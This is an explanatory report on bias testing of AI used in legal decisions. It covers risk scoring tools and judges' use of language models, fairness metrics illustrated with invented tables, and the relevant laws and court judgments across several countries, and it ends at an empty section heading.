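# Bias Testing of AI Used in Legal Decisions

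## Where AI enters legal decisions, and the terms a bias test uses

Judges, prison officials, parole boards and tribunals decide who waits for trial in jail, how long a sentence lasts, who leaves prison early and which party must hand over its documents. Some of these decisions now involve artificial intelligence (AI), either a scoring tool or a language model. A scoring tool turns facts about a person into a risk score or category. A language model produces text on request, and judges and their staff use it to look up law, summarise files or write drafts. A bias test is a planned measurement of whether such a system's outputs or errors differ between groups, such as Black and white defendants or women and men.

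Some of what is called "AI" in legal decisions is simple statistics. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of risk assessment in the adult US justice system. The method mentioned most often in those studies was logistic regression, a standard formula for turning weighted facts into a probability. The review found no language models or deep neural networks behind the scores in use. Simple tools still need testing, because a formula fitted to old court records can reproduce flaws in those records.

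### Scoring tools, from bail to release

The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) shows that several tools can score a defendant in one case. Before trial, a tool estimates whether the defendant will miss court or endanger the public, and a judge considers the estimate when deciding on release. The Public Safety Assessment is one such tool, and the federal courts have their own. At sentencing, some judges see a score for the likelihood of reoffending, from tools such as the Level of Service Inventory-Revised or COMPAS, which the company equivant sells. Prisons use scores to choose a facility, a housing unit or a programme. Most of the tools prisons use estimate reoffending after release, although an official placing a prisoner also has to consider the risk of violence in prison. Parole and probation officers use scores to set the level of supervision.

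The US Federal Bureau of Prisons currently uses PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to track how a prisoner's risk changes during the sentence. The Bureau also uses the result to help determine who is eligible under the rules on earned time, which is credit toward an earlier release or move to home confinement.

Scores like these are formally only advisory. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a study by Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that human decision-makers keep the authority but classes the tools as high-risk because the scores often influence what those people do. In *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, the retired judge MacKenzie (2026) argues that a score should be one factor among many in bail decisions and never the deciding ground for holding someone before trial. How freely a decision-maker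 can depart from a score depends on the rule governing its use. A judge at a bail hearing can disregard a score, but where a rule ties eligibility to a category, the category has much of its effect before anyone considers the individual case.

### Language models in the judge's office

A language model enters a decision differently, through what the judge reads. The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) is a well-documented case. Taxpayers had asked the tribunal to order the UK tax authority to disclose documents. On 22 August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall granted the application in part and added a postscript on his use of AI. The barrister McGurk reports in *Use of AI in the Tribunal* that the judge summarised the documents with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides on its own secure platform. He treated the summaries as a first draft,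 satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the software. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him as saying, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material."

That is about as careful as such use gets, but it still needs testing. A judge who checks a summary against the file will probably catch a false sentence, but an omission is harder to spot. If a model tended to shorten one type of litigant's arguments more than another's, the judge would start with an unbalanced view of the case even if every line of every summary were true.

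The Canadian lawyer Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, recounts a less careful use of AI, in which a Quebec judge used it to write a judgment that cited cases that did not exist. The province's courts responded with joint guidelines. Judges there may use a model to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, or to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use one to analyse facts, assess credibility, settle the outcome or draft reasons. The rules are less strict in England and Wales, where the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them, subject to "strict safeguards and robust testing".

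### How common these systems are

Warren and colleagues call risk assessment and prediction the most mature and widely deployed class of AI in criminal justice, but they concede that comprehensive data on adoption are limited. Atkinson and Casagrande cite research from the early 2000s which found that between 75% and 97% of probation, parole and community corrections agencies used a risk assessment tool. That figure probably still gives the right impression of how common the tools are, but it is old and covers paper checklists as well as software. States also use different tools, and many build their own from data they do not publish.

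A recent survey of language model use, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), drew a random sample of 502 US federal judges in late 2025 and received 112 responses. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Very few used AI to inform decisions (4.5%) or to draft documents filed in cases (1.8%, or two judges).

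These numbers are less reliable than they look. Fewer than one judge in four answered, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" just after naming an AI tool they use at work. Judges also reported more use by their staff than by themselves, with 39.8% saying that others in their chambers did legal research with AI. Jaitley and colleagues suspect that judges undercount what their clerks do. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use. Anyone testing the language models in a courthouse may first have to find out which ones are used there.

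### One prisoner's path through a scoring tool

According to the Department of Justice, scoring tools usually combine factors into a total, then convert that total into a category using thresholds chosen in advance. The cut-point is the score at which a person moves into a higher category. The simplest tools add up the factors, and more complex ones weight them by regression or machine learning. Some tools use more than 100 factors and others fewer than ten. Some factors are fixed, such as criminal history, and some can change, such as the time since a prisoner last broke a rule.

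Take an invented prisoner, Cole, and an invented tool with scores from 0 to 10. The points below belong to no real instrument.

| Fact that the caseworker enters | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 27 (anyone under 30) | 3 |
| Three earlier convictions, one point each | 3 |
| One disciplinary report in the past year | 2 |
| One rehabilitation programme completed | −1 |
| **Total** | **7** |

The cut-point is 7, so Cole is in the high-risk category. In this invented prison, people in the low-risk category may use their earned time to move early to home confinement, while people in the high-risk category need the warden's approval. Cole's file therefore goes to the warden, who sees the category, reads the rest of the record and approves or denies the move.

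One more completed programme would have put Cole at 6, below the cut-point, and he would not have needed to ask. Without the disciplinary report, which an officer chose to write, he would have scored 5. An unfair difference between groups could come from that officer, the analyst who gave youth three points, whoever set the cut-point at 7, or the warden. A test of the scores alone can miss unfairness in the warden's decisions.

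### Counting the errors

To see how the tool performs, suppose that the prison scores 1,000 people, releases them all, and checks three years later which of them the police have rearrested. Here, the outcome label, meaning the recorded event that a tool is trained and tested to predict, is rearrest within three years. It records what the police did, which can differ from what the person did. The counts are invented too.

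| Score | Category | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Low | 40 | 350 | 390 |
| 4–6 | Low | 80 | 280 | 360 |
| 7–10 | High | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| **All** | | **300** | **700** | **1,000** |

This table yields five measures. The last column of the next table gives their values if the prison lowered the cut-point from 7 to 4, so that the middle row also counted as high risk.

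| Measure | Definition | Cut-point 7 | Cut-point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group to whom the outcome happens | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Among people to whom the outcome did not happen, the share rated high risk | 70 ÷ 700 = 10% | 350 ÷ 700 = 50% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Among people to whom the outcome did happen, the share rated low risk | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% | 40 ÷ 300 = 13% |
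| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Among people rated high risk, the share to whom the outcome happened | 180 ÷ 250 = 72% | 260 ÷ 610 = 43% |
| AUC | Chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than one without it | 0.79 | 0.79 |

People often confuse the denominators. Seventy people were placed in the high category and stayed free of arrest. They make up 10% of everyone who stayed free of arrest, which is the FPR, and 28% of everyone in the high category, which is 1 minus the PPV. Both figures correctly describe the same 70 people, but 28% sounds far worse than 10%. The long public dispute over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants was largely about which denominator to use.

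A man who scores 8 and is not arrested again is a "false positive" only in the sense that he bore the consequences of a high rating. The outcome does not prove his score wrong, because the tool's own record shows that 72% of people in the high category were arrested again and more than a quarter were not.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", compares each of the 300 people whom the police rearrested with each of the 700 whom they did not, which makes 210,000 pairs. The rearrested person is in a higher score band in 141,400 pairs, and the two share a band in 49,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (141,400 + 24,500) ÷ 210,000 = 0.79. Using exact scores instead of three bands would change the result slightly. A tool that ranked people at random would get 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

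AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change when the cut-point moves, even though the FPR here rises from 10% to 50%. A developer can therefore quote a respectable AUC for a tool that puts half of all harmless people in the high category. Plain accuracy also misleads. The tool at cut-point 7 put 810 of the 1,000 people in the right category, but labeling everyone "low risk" would have been right for 700 of them.

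To test for bias, testers make this table separately for each group and compare the results. This works for scoring tools because each person is assigned a category and later has an outcome. A language model's summary of a tax file has neither, so anyone testing the model must first decide what counts as an error.

### Three things called bias

Atkinson and Casagrande complain that research in this field uses the word "bias" unclearly and inconsistently. Researchers use it in at least three senses, and a system can be biased in any one of them without being biased in the others.

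Systematic statistical error means that estimates consistently miss in the same direction. The same review gives the example of the Static Risk Assessment, a tool that gave people convicted of murder lower risk scores because its training data showed few new arrests among them. That was probably because many were still in prison, where they had little chance to appear in later arrest records. The tool would therefore understate the risk of anyone with a murder conviction who was released. This is an error whether or not it affects one race or sex more than another.

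Unequal results between groups are differences in what happens to people, such as more high ratings or more false positives in one group. They can arise without any statistical error. For example, Cole's tool gives three points to everyone under 30. If younger people really are arrested again more often, those points may make the scores more accurate, but young prisoners will still be overrepresented in the high category. Statistics alone cannot determine whether that is fair.

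Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and US law has two main forms of it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. A tool that added two points for being Black would be a clear example, and the Department of Justice notes that some early instruments did use race as a factor, though modern ones do not. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face places an unjustified heavier burden on a protected group. Suppose a tool adds a point for every time the police have stopped a person. If officers stop Black residents more often than white residents who behave the same way, Black defendants will collect more points. Atkinson and Casagrande list police stops, ZIP code, income and employment history among the facts that can stand in for race in this way, and these facts remain in the data even if the race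 column is deleted.

Disparate impact requires that the heavier burden on one group also be unjustified, which an error rate alone cannot show. Suppose a tool rates as high risk 15% of the Black prisoners who were never rearrested, but only 8% of the white prisoners who were never rearrested. These results are unequal, but a tester would need a separate calculation to determine whether the scores overstate Black prisoners' risk, and a court would have to decide whether anyone broke the law.

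## What the law requires

Courts usually decide whether an unequal result is unlawful only after a system has affected someone. Other laws apply earlier and require public bodies or software companies to look for unequal results. There are few of these laws, given the stakes. The European Union has the most detailed ones, but their main duties do not start until December 2027. In the United States, one federal statute requires a yearly review of the prison tool PATTERN, and some states regulate pretrial tools. Elsewhere, testers mostly have to rely on general duties of equality or accuracy, which judges have applied to software case by case.

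### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A prison service that buys a scoring tool is a deployer, but if it builds the tool itself, it is both provider and deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the resulting text.

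The duty to look for bias applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and three of its headings are relevant to legal decisions.

| Point in Annex III | Use |
|---|---|
| 6(a) | Assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime |
| 6(c) | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution |
| 6(d) | Assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, if not solely by profiling; assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour |
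| 6(e) | Profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime |
| 7(b) | Assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk of a person entering a member state |
| 7(c) | Helping authorities examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including the evidence |
| 8(a) | Helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts; similar uses in alternative dispute resolution |

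Points 6(b) and 7(a) add polygraphs and similar tools. Point 6 is headed "law enforcement", which the Act defines to include carrying out criminal penalties. A score that a prison uses to decide on early release therefore falls under point 6(d), even if no police officer sees it.

A European prison has to check that its tool is legal before planning a bias test. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Cole's invented tool, which turned his age and record into points, does something close to that. The ban might apply if the total alone settled his risk, but the tool would more likely be a permitted high-risk system if the total was only one part of a caseworker's assessment.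 How much the caseworker has to add is unclear.

The Act may not cover some very simple tools. Its definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only apply rules written by people. A points sheet drawn up by a committee would probably be outside the Act. The status of a regression formula fitted to court records is less clear, and a prudent agency would treat it as covered.

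Point 8(a) is broad enough to cover most of what a judge might use a language model for, but Article 6(3) narrows it. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The Act gives four situations where this can apply, such as when the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. A provider might argue that summarising a file is preparatory. A critic might reply that a summary shapes what the judge knows about the case, so it can influence the outcome. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people.

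The Commission should have published guidelines on these questions by 2 February 2026. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

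Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. General chatbots are not built for judges, so a court administration that adopts one to analyse cases could become responsible for the provider's testing as well as its own.

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 10 contains the Act's central rule on bias. Under paragraph 2(f), the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Paragraph 2(g) requires the provider to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any biases it finds. The Act stresses cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a high score may bring closer supervision, which catches more rule-breaking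 and so raises the person's next score.

The article also requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure, so a company that trains a system on rearrests should explain what it takes a rearrest to show. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the system, and they must reflect the geographical and institutional setting. A company selling Belgian prisons a tool built on Dutch records could not simply assume that the results would hold there. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to the data used to test it.

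Read literally, though, Article 10 is about data sets, so a provider could check that each ethnic group appears in the right proportion without calculating a false positive rate for any of them. Article 9 partly closes this gap by requiring testing before a system goes on the market. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to the system's purpose and defined in advance by the provider. Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups.

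The provider chooses both the metric and the threshold. Suppose the Dutch company writes, before testing, that false positive rates for any two ethnic groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points. If the test finds a gap of 8, the company has failed by its own standard and must act. If it had written 10, the same tool would have passed. It could also have compared positive predictive values instead, in which case its documents might never have shown the 8-point gap. An authority could still object that the metric or threshold did not suit the tool's purpose, but the Act sets no figure for it to cite. Anyone judging a provider's test should therefore ask for the dated document in which the provider set its threshold, and for the reasons behind that choice.

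Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis from the University of Vienna, argues that the Act is a product-safety law that regulates bias as a technical defect and leaves discrimination to existing equality law. The Act's text supports that reading. A company that skips a step in Articles 9 and 10 breaches the Act even if its tool treats everyone alike. A company can also follow every step and still sell a tool that a court later finds discriminatory, so passing the Act's tests should not reassure a prison's lawyers much about a discrimination claim.

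Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. Article 26 does not require them to compare error rates between groups.

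Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies must complete before they first use a high-risk system of the kinds listed above. The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the body will use the system, and for how long and how often it will do so;
- the kinds of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms that they risk;
- how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

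The body sends the results to the supervisory authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or one by the provider. Since the 2026 amendment, it may also reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

An impact assessment can satisfy most of Article 27 without testing the tool for bias. A prison service could write that "the tool may overstate the risk of Roma prisoners" and name an officer to deal with complaints, without measuring whether the tool does overstate their risk. The assessment is still useful to a tester because it records the groups and harms that a test should cover. If the provider's instructions contain no results for one of those groups, the service should obtain them before using the tool.

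### Permission to use data on race and health

Testing an AI system for ethnic bias requires data on people's ethnicity. EU data protection law places ethnicity among its "special categories" of data, along with health, religion and sexual orientation, and normally forbids organisations to process such data without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias by sex or age is legally easier.

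The original AI Act gave a ground for bias testing only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's amending regulation moved this rule into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other systems. The explanation in its recitals is that bias can also result from what deployers do. Both providers and deployers may use special-category data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if they meet six conditions:

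1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect it.
3. Only authorised people have access, under duties of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
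6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth condition complicates independent testing because, on its face, it prevents a prison service from sending prisoners' ethnicity data to a university for analysis. The service might have to run the outside researchers' code itself and share only the resulting tables, or bring the researchers under its own authority. The fifth condition makes repeat testing harder, since a service that deletes ethnicity data after correcting a bias cannot use the same data to check whether the correction lasted. A sensible approach is to settle both points with a data protection lawyer before collecting any data.

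Article 4a does not oblige deployers to detect or correct bias. A prison service may therefore test its tool by ethnicity, but this article doesn't require it to. The permission already applies, well before the main duties begin. According to the recitals, this lets providers of high-risk systems start testing early. Agencies that have long said data protection law forbids them to check for bias now have a much weaker argument.

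### When the EU duties start, and the missing standard

The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including Articles 9, 10, 13, 26 and 27, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but if it is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A prison service that installs a tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years without the testing that the Act will require of newer tools.

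EU legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Once a harmonised standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

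The planned standard on bias is prEN 18283. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's project page, lists it as a draft dated November 2026. The standard's scope includes bias from the design of an algorithm as well as bias in data, which is wider than a narrow reading of Article 10. But it also describes this bias as "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If that wording survives, companies will decide which biases they manage under the standard.

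The final text may also leave known objections unresolved. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that AI standards can skip the usual formal vote after a positive public enquiry. In that case, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubt that standards bodies should be answering these questions. They point out that Article 10 relies on committees with mainly technical expertise to define how bias should be handled, although people disagree about what fairness means. A committee could settle that disagreement itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus that may not exist. They also expect a single text covering many uses to be hard to write, because guidance precise enough to be useful would fit only some systems. CEN and CENELEC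 have already approved two earlier documents on data quality and unwanted bias, but Davis and Schmidt think these avoid the hardest questions. They concede that criticising this arrangement is easier than proposing a better one. For now, no standard tells providers which measure to use.

### The United States: one tool with its own statute

In 2018, Congress passed the First Step Act, which required the Attorney General to develop a risk and needs assessment system for federal prisons, now known as PATTERN. The Act also contains what may be the world's most specific legal requirement to test a scoring tool for bias. Every year, the Attorney General must review the system, statistically validate its tools and publish the results. The review must compare the reoffending rates of "similarly classified prisoners" and identify unwarranted disparities, including those between demographic groups.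 The Attorney General must then make the revisions he or she considers appropriate, including updates that reduce those disparities as far as possible.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of Black prisoners and 70% of white prisoners in the high-risk category reoffend. The category then overstates the risk of Black prisoners relative to white prisoners. This is differential prediction, in which people with the same score have different outcome rates depending on their group. Congress ordered reviewers to compare outcomes among people with the same rating. It did not mention false positive rates, which are the share of people who did not reoffend who had been rated high-risk.

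The words "unwarranted" and "appropriate" leave the Attorney General a lot of discretion. The Act sets no numerical threshold for an unwarranted disparity and no rule for weighing a smaller disparity against a less accurate tool. Publishing the yearly reviews is still useful, because it has given outsiders figures by race that few agencies release voluntarily.

Federal rules on AI in general have changed more often, because most of them are policies that a president can withdraw. The Department of Justice's 2024 report lists a decade of them, including the order from President Biden under which the Department wrote the report. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Some obligations are harder to remove because they rest on statutes. In 2020, for instance, Congress required the White House's Office of Management and Budget to identify best practices for assessing and mitigating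 discriminatory effects of AI.

The Office of Management and Budget issued its current framework, memo M-25-21, in April 2025. The memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Existing systems had to comply by April 2026, after which agencies were to stop using any that did not, unless an official granted a waiver. PATTERN seems to fit the definition, since its categories help determine which prisoners can use their earned time. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced explicitly required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination. The new memo requires them to consider effects on civil rights and civil liberties, which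 is more general and easier to satisfy with a brief written statement. Neither memo binds the courts or the states.

In the same month, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allowed. In December 2025, the Department of Justice deleted the disparate impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination by recipients of federal money, including many state courts, prisons and probation agencies. Private individuals had been unable to sue under these provisions since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, so enforcement had depended mainly on the government.

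A defendant can still bring a constitutional claim but must prove a discriminatory purpose, because the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that an unequal effect is not enough. A discriminatory purpose is difficult to prove when a formula has no race variable. The change removes one reason state agencies had for testing without a specific order, but it does not forbid agencies to test for unequal results. It also does not affect the First Step Act, which only Congress can amend.

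### State laws on pretrial tools

Several states have filled part of the gap for tools that judges consult at bail hearings. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years. Its definition of validation covers both accuracy and "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity, so an agency cannot comply by publishing only an overall AUC. In New York, the tools that pretrial services use must be validated and regularly revalidated, and their results must be free from discrimination. New Jersey's bail reform law requires its instrument to gather demographic information and bars discriminatory release recommendations.

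Idaho's 2019 law instead opens the data and records behind a pretrial tool to public inspection and stops developers from withholding them as trade secrets. It doesn't require anyone to test for bias, but it allows a defence lawyer or a university to do so. In practice, this may be more useful than a vague duty to test, if somebody has the money and skill to use the records.

Colorado's AI law attracted more attention than any of these. As passed in 2024, it required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It covered consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, government services and legal services, but did not name bail, sentencing or parole. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then changed the law again in 2026. Compliance checklists based on the 2024 text are therefore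 unreliable, and anyone testing a system in Colorado needs the current statute.

### General duties in Britain and Canada, and court rules in Brazil and India

Britain has no statute on bias testing, but section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This public sector equality duty applies to the police, prisons and probation. It concerns how an authority reaches its decisions, so an authority can breach it without discriminating against anyone.

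Schedule 18 of the Act exempts judicial functions, and work that others do on a judge's instructions, from the duty. A tribunal judge who uses Copilot Chat to summarise a file is therefore probably exempt, but the ministry that buys and supplies the software is not. The promise of "robust testing" in the English judiciary's own policy statement matters most where the statute does not apply.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more concrete. Before launching a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The department must also test the data and the model for unintended bias, and monitor results after launch. Systems at higher levels need outside review. The directive covers federal administrative decisions, including those in which software only assists an official. It does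 not cover the courts, the provinces, or systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in 2025. It requires courts to take steps to prevent discriminatory results from AI and to correct any they find. If a court cannot eliminate a discriminatory bias, it must stop using the system, a stricter consequence than anything in Article 10 of the EU AI Act. The resolution also prohibits basing judicial decisions on systems that rate people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending. A Brazilian judge could not rely on a tool like COMPAS at sentencing, even if the tool performed well in testing.

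In 2025, the High Court of Kerala became the first Indian high court to adopt a policy on AI use, which applies to its district courts. Judges may use approved tools for limited tasks and must verify the results, but they may never use AI to reach findings or decide cases. Courts must record each use. The policy warns of bias but does not set out any comparison of results between groups, though a tester could sample the recorded uses.

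### Three judgments on what an authority must know

General duties leave judges to decide how much testing is enough. Three courts have considered the question in detail. None found that the software before it was biased, but they disagreed about how far an authority may rely on a tool that nobody has checked for bias.

**State v. Loomis (Wisconsin, 2016).** Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not check his scores while the company that made COMPAS kept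 its formula secret, because the tool described groups of people like him rather than him as an individual, and because it took account of his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that the defendant could check his own answers against the record and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also accepted that including sex made the scores more accurate. But it ruled that judges may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that every report containing COMPAS scores must carry a written warning. Among other things, the warning states that the formula is secret, that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

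The court knew that the local study did not exist, but it only told judges so and let them use the scores without one. A judge who reads that a tool may be biased, but not by how much or in which direction for the defendant, can hardly adjust for it. Because Loomis brought no equal protection claim, the court also left open the main issue of whether a racial disparity in COMPAS scores would be unconstitutional and how large it would have to be. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

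**Ewert v. Canada (2018).** Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, had spent about thirty years in federal custody. The Correctional Service of Canada used five instruments to assess him for psychopathy and risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Service had known of this concern since 2000.

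The Supreme Court of Canada decided the case under a rule in federal corrections law that requires the Service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The rule does not mention bias, but a majority held that it covers the results of risk tools as well as facts in a file, and that the Service had breached it by using the tools for years without investigating them. To keep using them, the Service had to research whether their accuracy varied between Indigenous and other prisoners, and by how much. Depending on the result, it might have to change the tools or stop using them. Two judges disagreed in part, reading the rule as one about record-keeping.

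Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including one for discrimination, for lack of evidence. He hadn't proved that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, and he could hardly have done so without the research that the Service had failed to do. The judgment therefore requires the authority to do the testing only under the accuracy rule. The court did not specify how much variation would be too much or which statistic should be used to measure it. Still, the judgment is the closest that a supreme court has come to ordering a bias test of a risk tool, and its reasoning could apply to any authority with a legal duty to keep accurate information.

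**R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020)** is the leading British authority on testing software for bias, although it concerned live facial recognition rather than a scoring tool of the kind that judges use. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. Cameras probably scanned Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, on a shopping street in Cardiff in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He argued, among other things, that the police had breached the public sector equality duty because they had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities.

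The Court of Appeal agreed. The force had not satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The judges understood the manufacturer's commercial reasons for withholding its training data but found them irrelevant, because an authority cannot delegate its equality duty to a supplier. They also found that having an officer check every match before acting was not enough, since officers make mistakes too.

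The force had some figures on the race and sex of people whom the software had matched with the watchlist. These could not settle the matter, partly because the police had deleted the data of everyone who did not match. Without knowing how many women or Black people had walked past the cameras, nobody could calculate a false positive rate for either group. A test of any system should therefore include records of people whom the system did not flag.

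The court did not decide whether the software was biased or specify a test that would have satisfied it. "Unacceptable" bias implies that some bias is acceptable, but the judgment gives no figure. The judgment still has a much stronger practical effect than *Loomis*, because it counted a supplier's secrecy against the police in Cardiff, while the Wisconsin court responded to secrecy with a line in a warning.

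### Fairness measures and pass marks in these laws

None of these laws sets a pass mark, and only one of them clearly identifies a comparison to make.

| Law or judgment | What the tester must compare | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Metrics that the provider chooses in advance | The provider's own threshold |
| First Step Act (US) | Reoffending rates of people with the same classification, by demographic group | None; reduce disparities as far as possible |
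| Memo M-25-21 (US) | Nothing specific | None |
| California's pretrial law | "Any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity | None |
| Equality Act 2010 (UK), with *Bridges* | Whether bias by race or sex is "unacceptable" | None |
| Canada's directive | Whether data and model show unintended bias | None |
| *Ewert* (Canada) | Whether accuracy varies between Indigenous and other prisoners | None |
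| Resolution 615 (Brazil) | Whether results are discriminatory | None; stop if the bias cannot be eliminated |

The First Step Act is the exception. It requires a comparison close to calibration within groups, where the same score means the same probability of the outcome in every group, but Congress left the statistical method to the reviewers. *Ewert* also suggests calibration, because a tool whose accuracy varies between cultures will often give the same score to people with different real risks. But "accuracy" could also mean an AUC for each group, and the court did not specify which measure it meant.

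Testers sometimes borrow the four-fifths rule from employment law. Under US federal guidelines of 1978, a hiring test raises suspicion if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool rates 60% of white prisoners and 45% of Black prisoners as low risk, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. None of the laws in the table applies this rule to risk scores. There is also good reason to hesitate before using it, because it compares only how often each group gets the favourable rating, not what members of either group later did. A tester who adopts the rule is making a choice about fairness that no legislator has made for risk tools, and should defend that choice in the test plan.

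## Choosing the outcome, the data and the groups to test

Before a tester can fill in a table like the one for Cole's prison, somebody has to decide which recorded event counts as the outcome, whose records to include and which group each person belongs to. A bad decision can make a biased tool look fair or a fair one look biased, and the later calculations will not reveal the mistake.

### Rearrest, reconviction and violent rearrest

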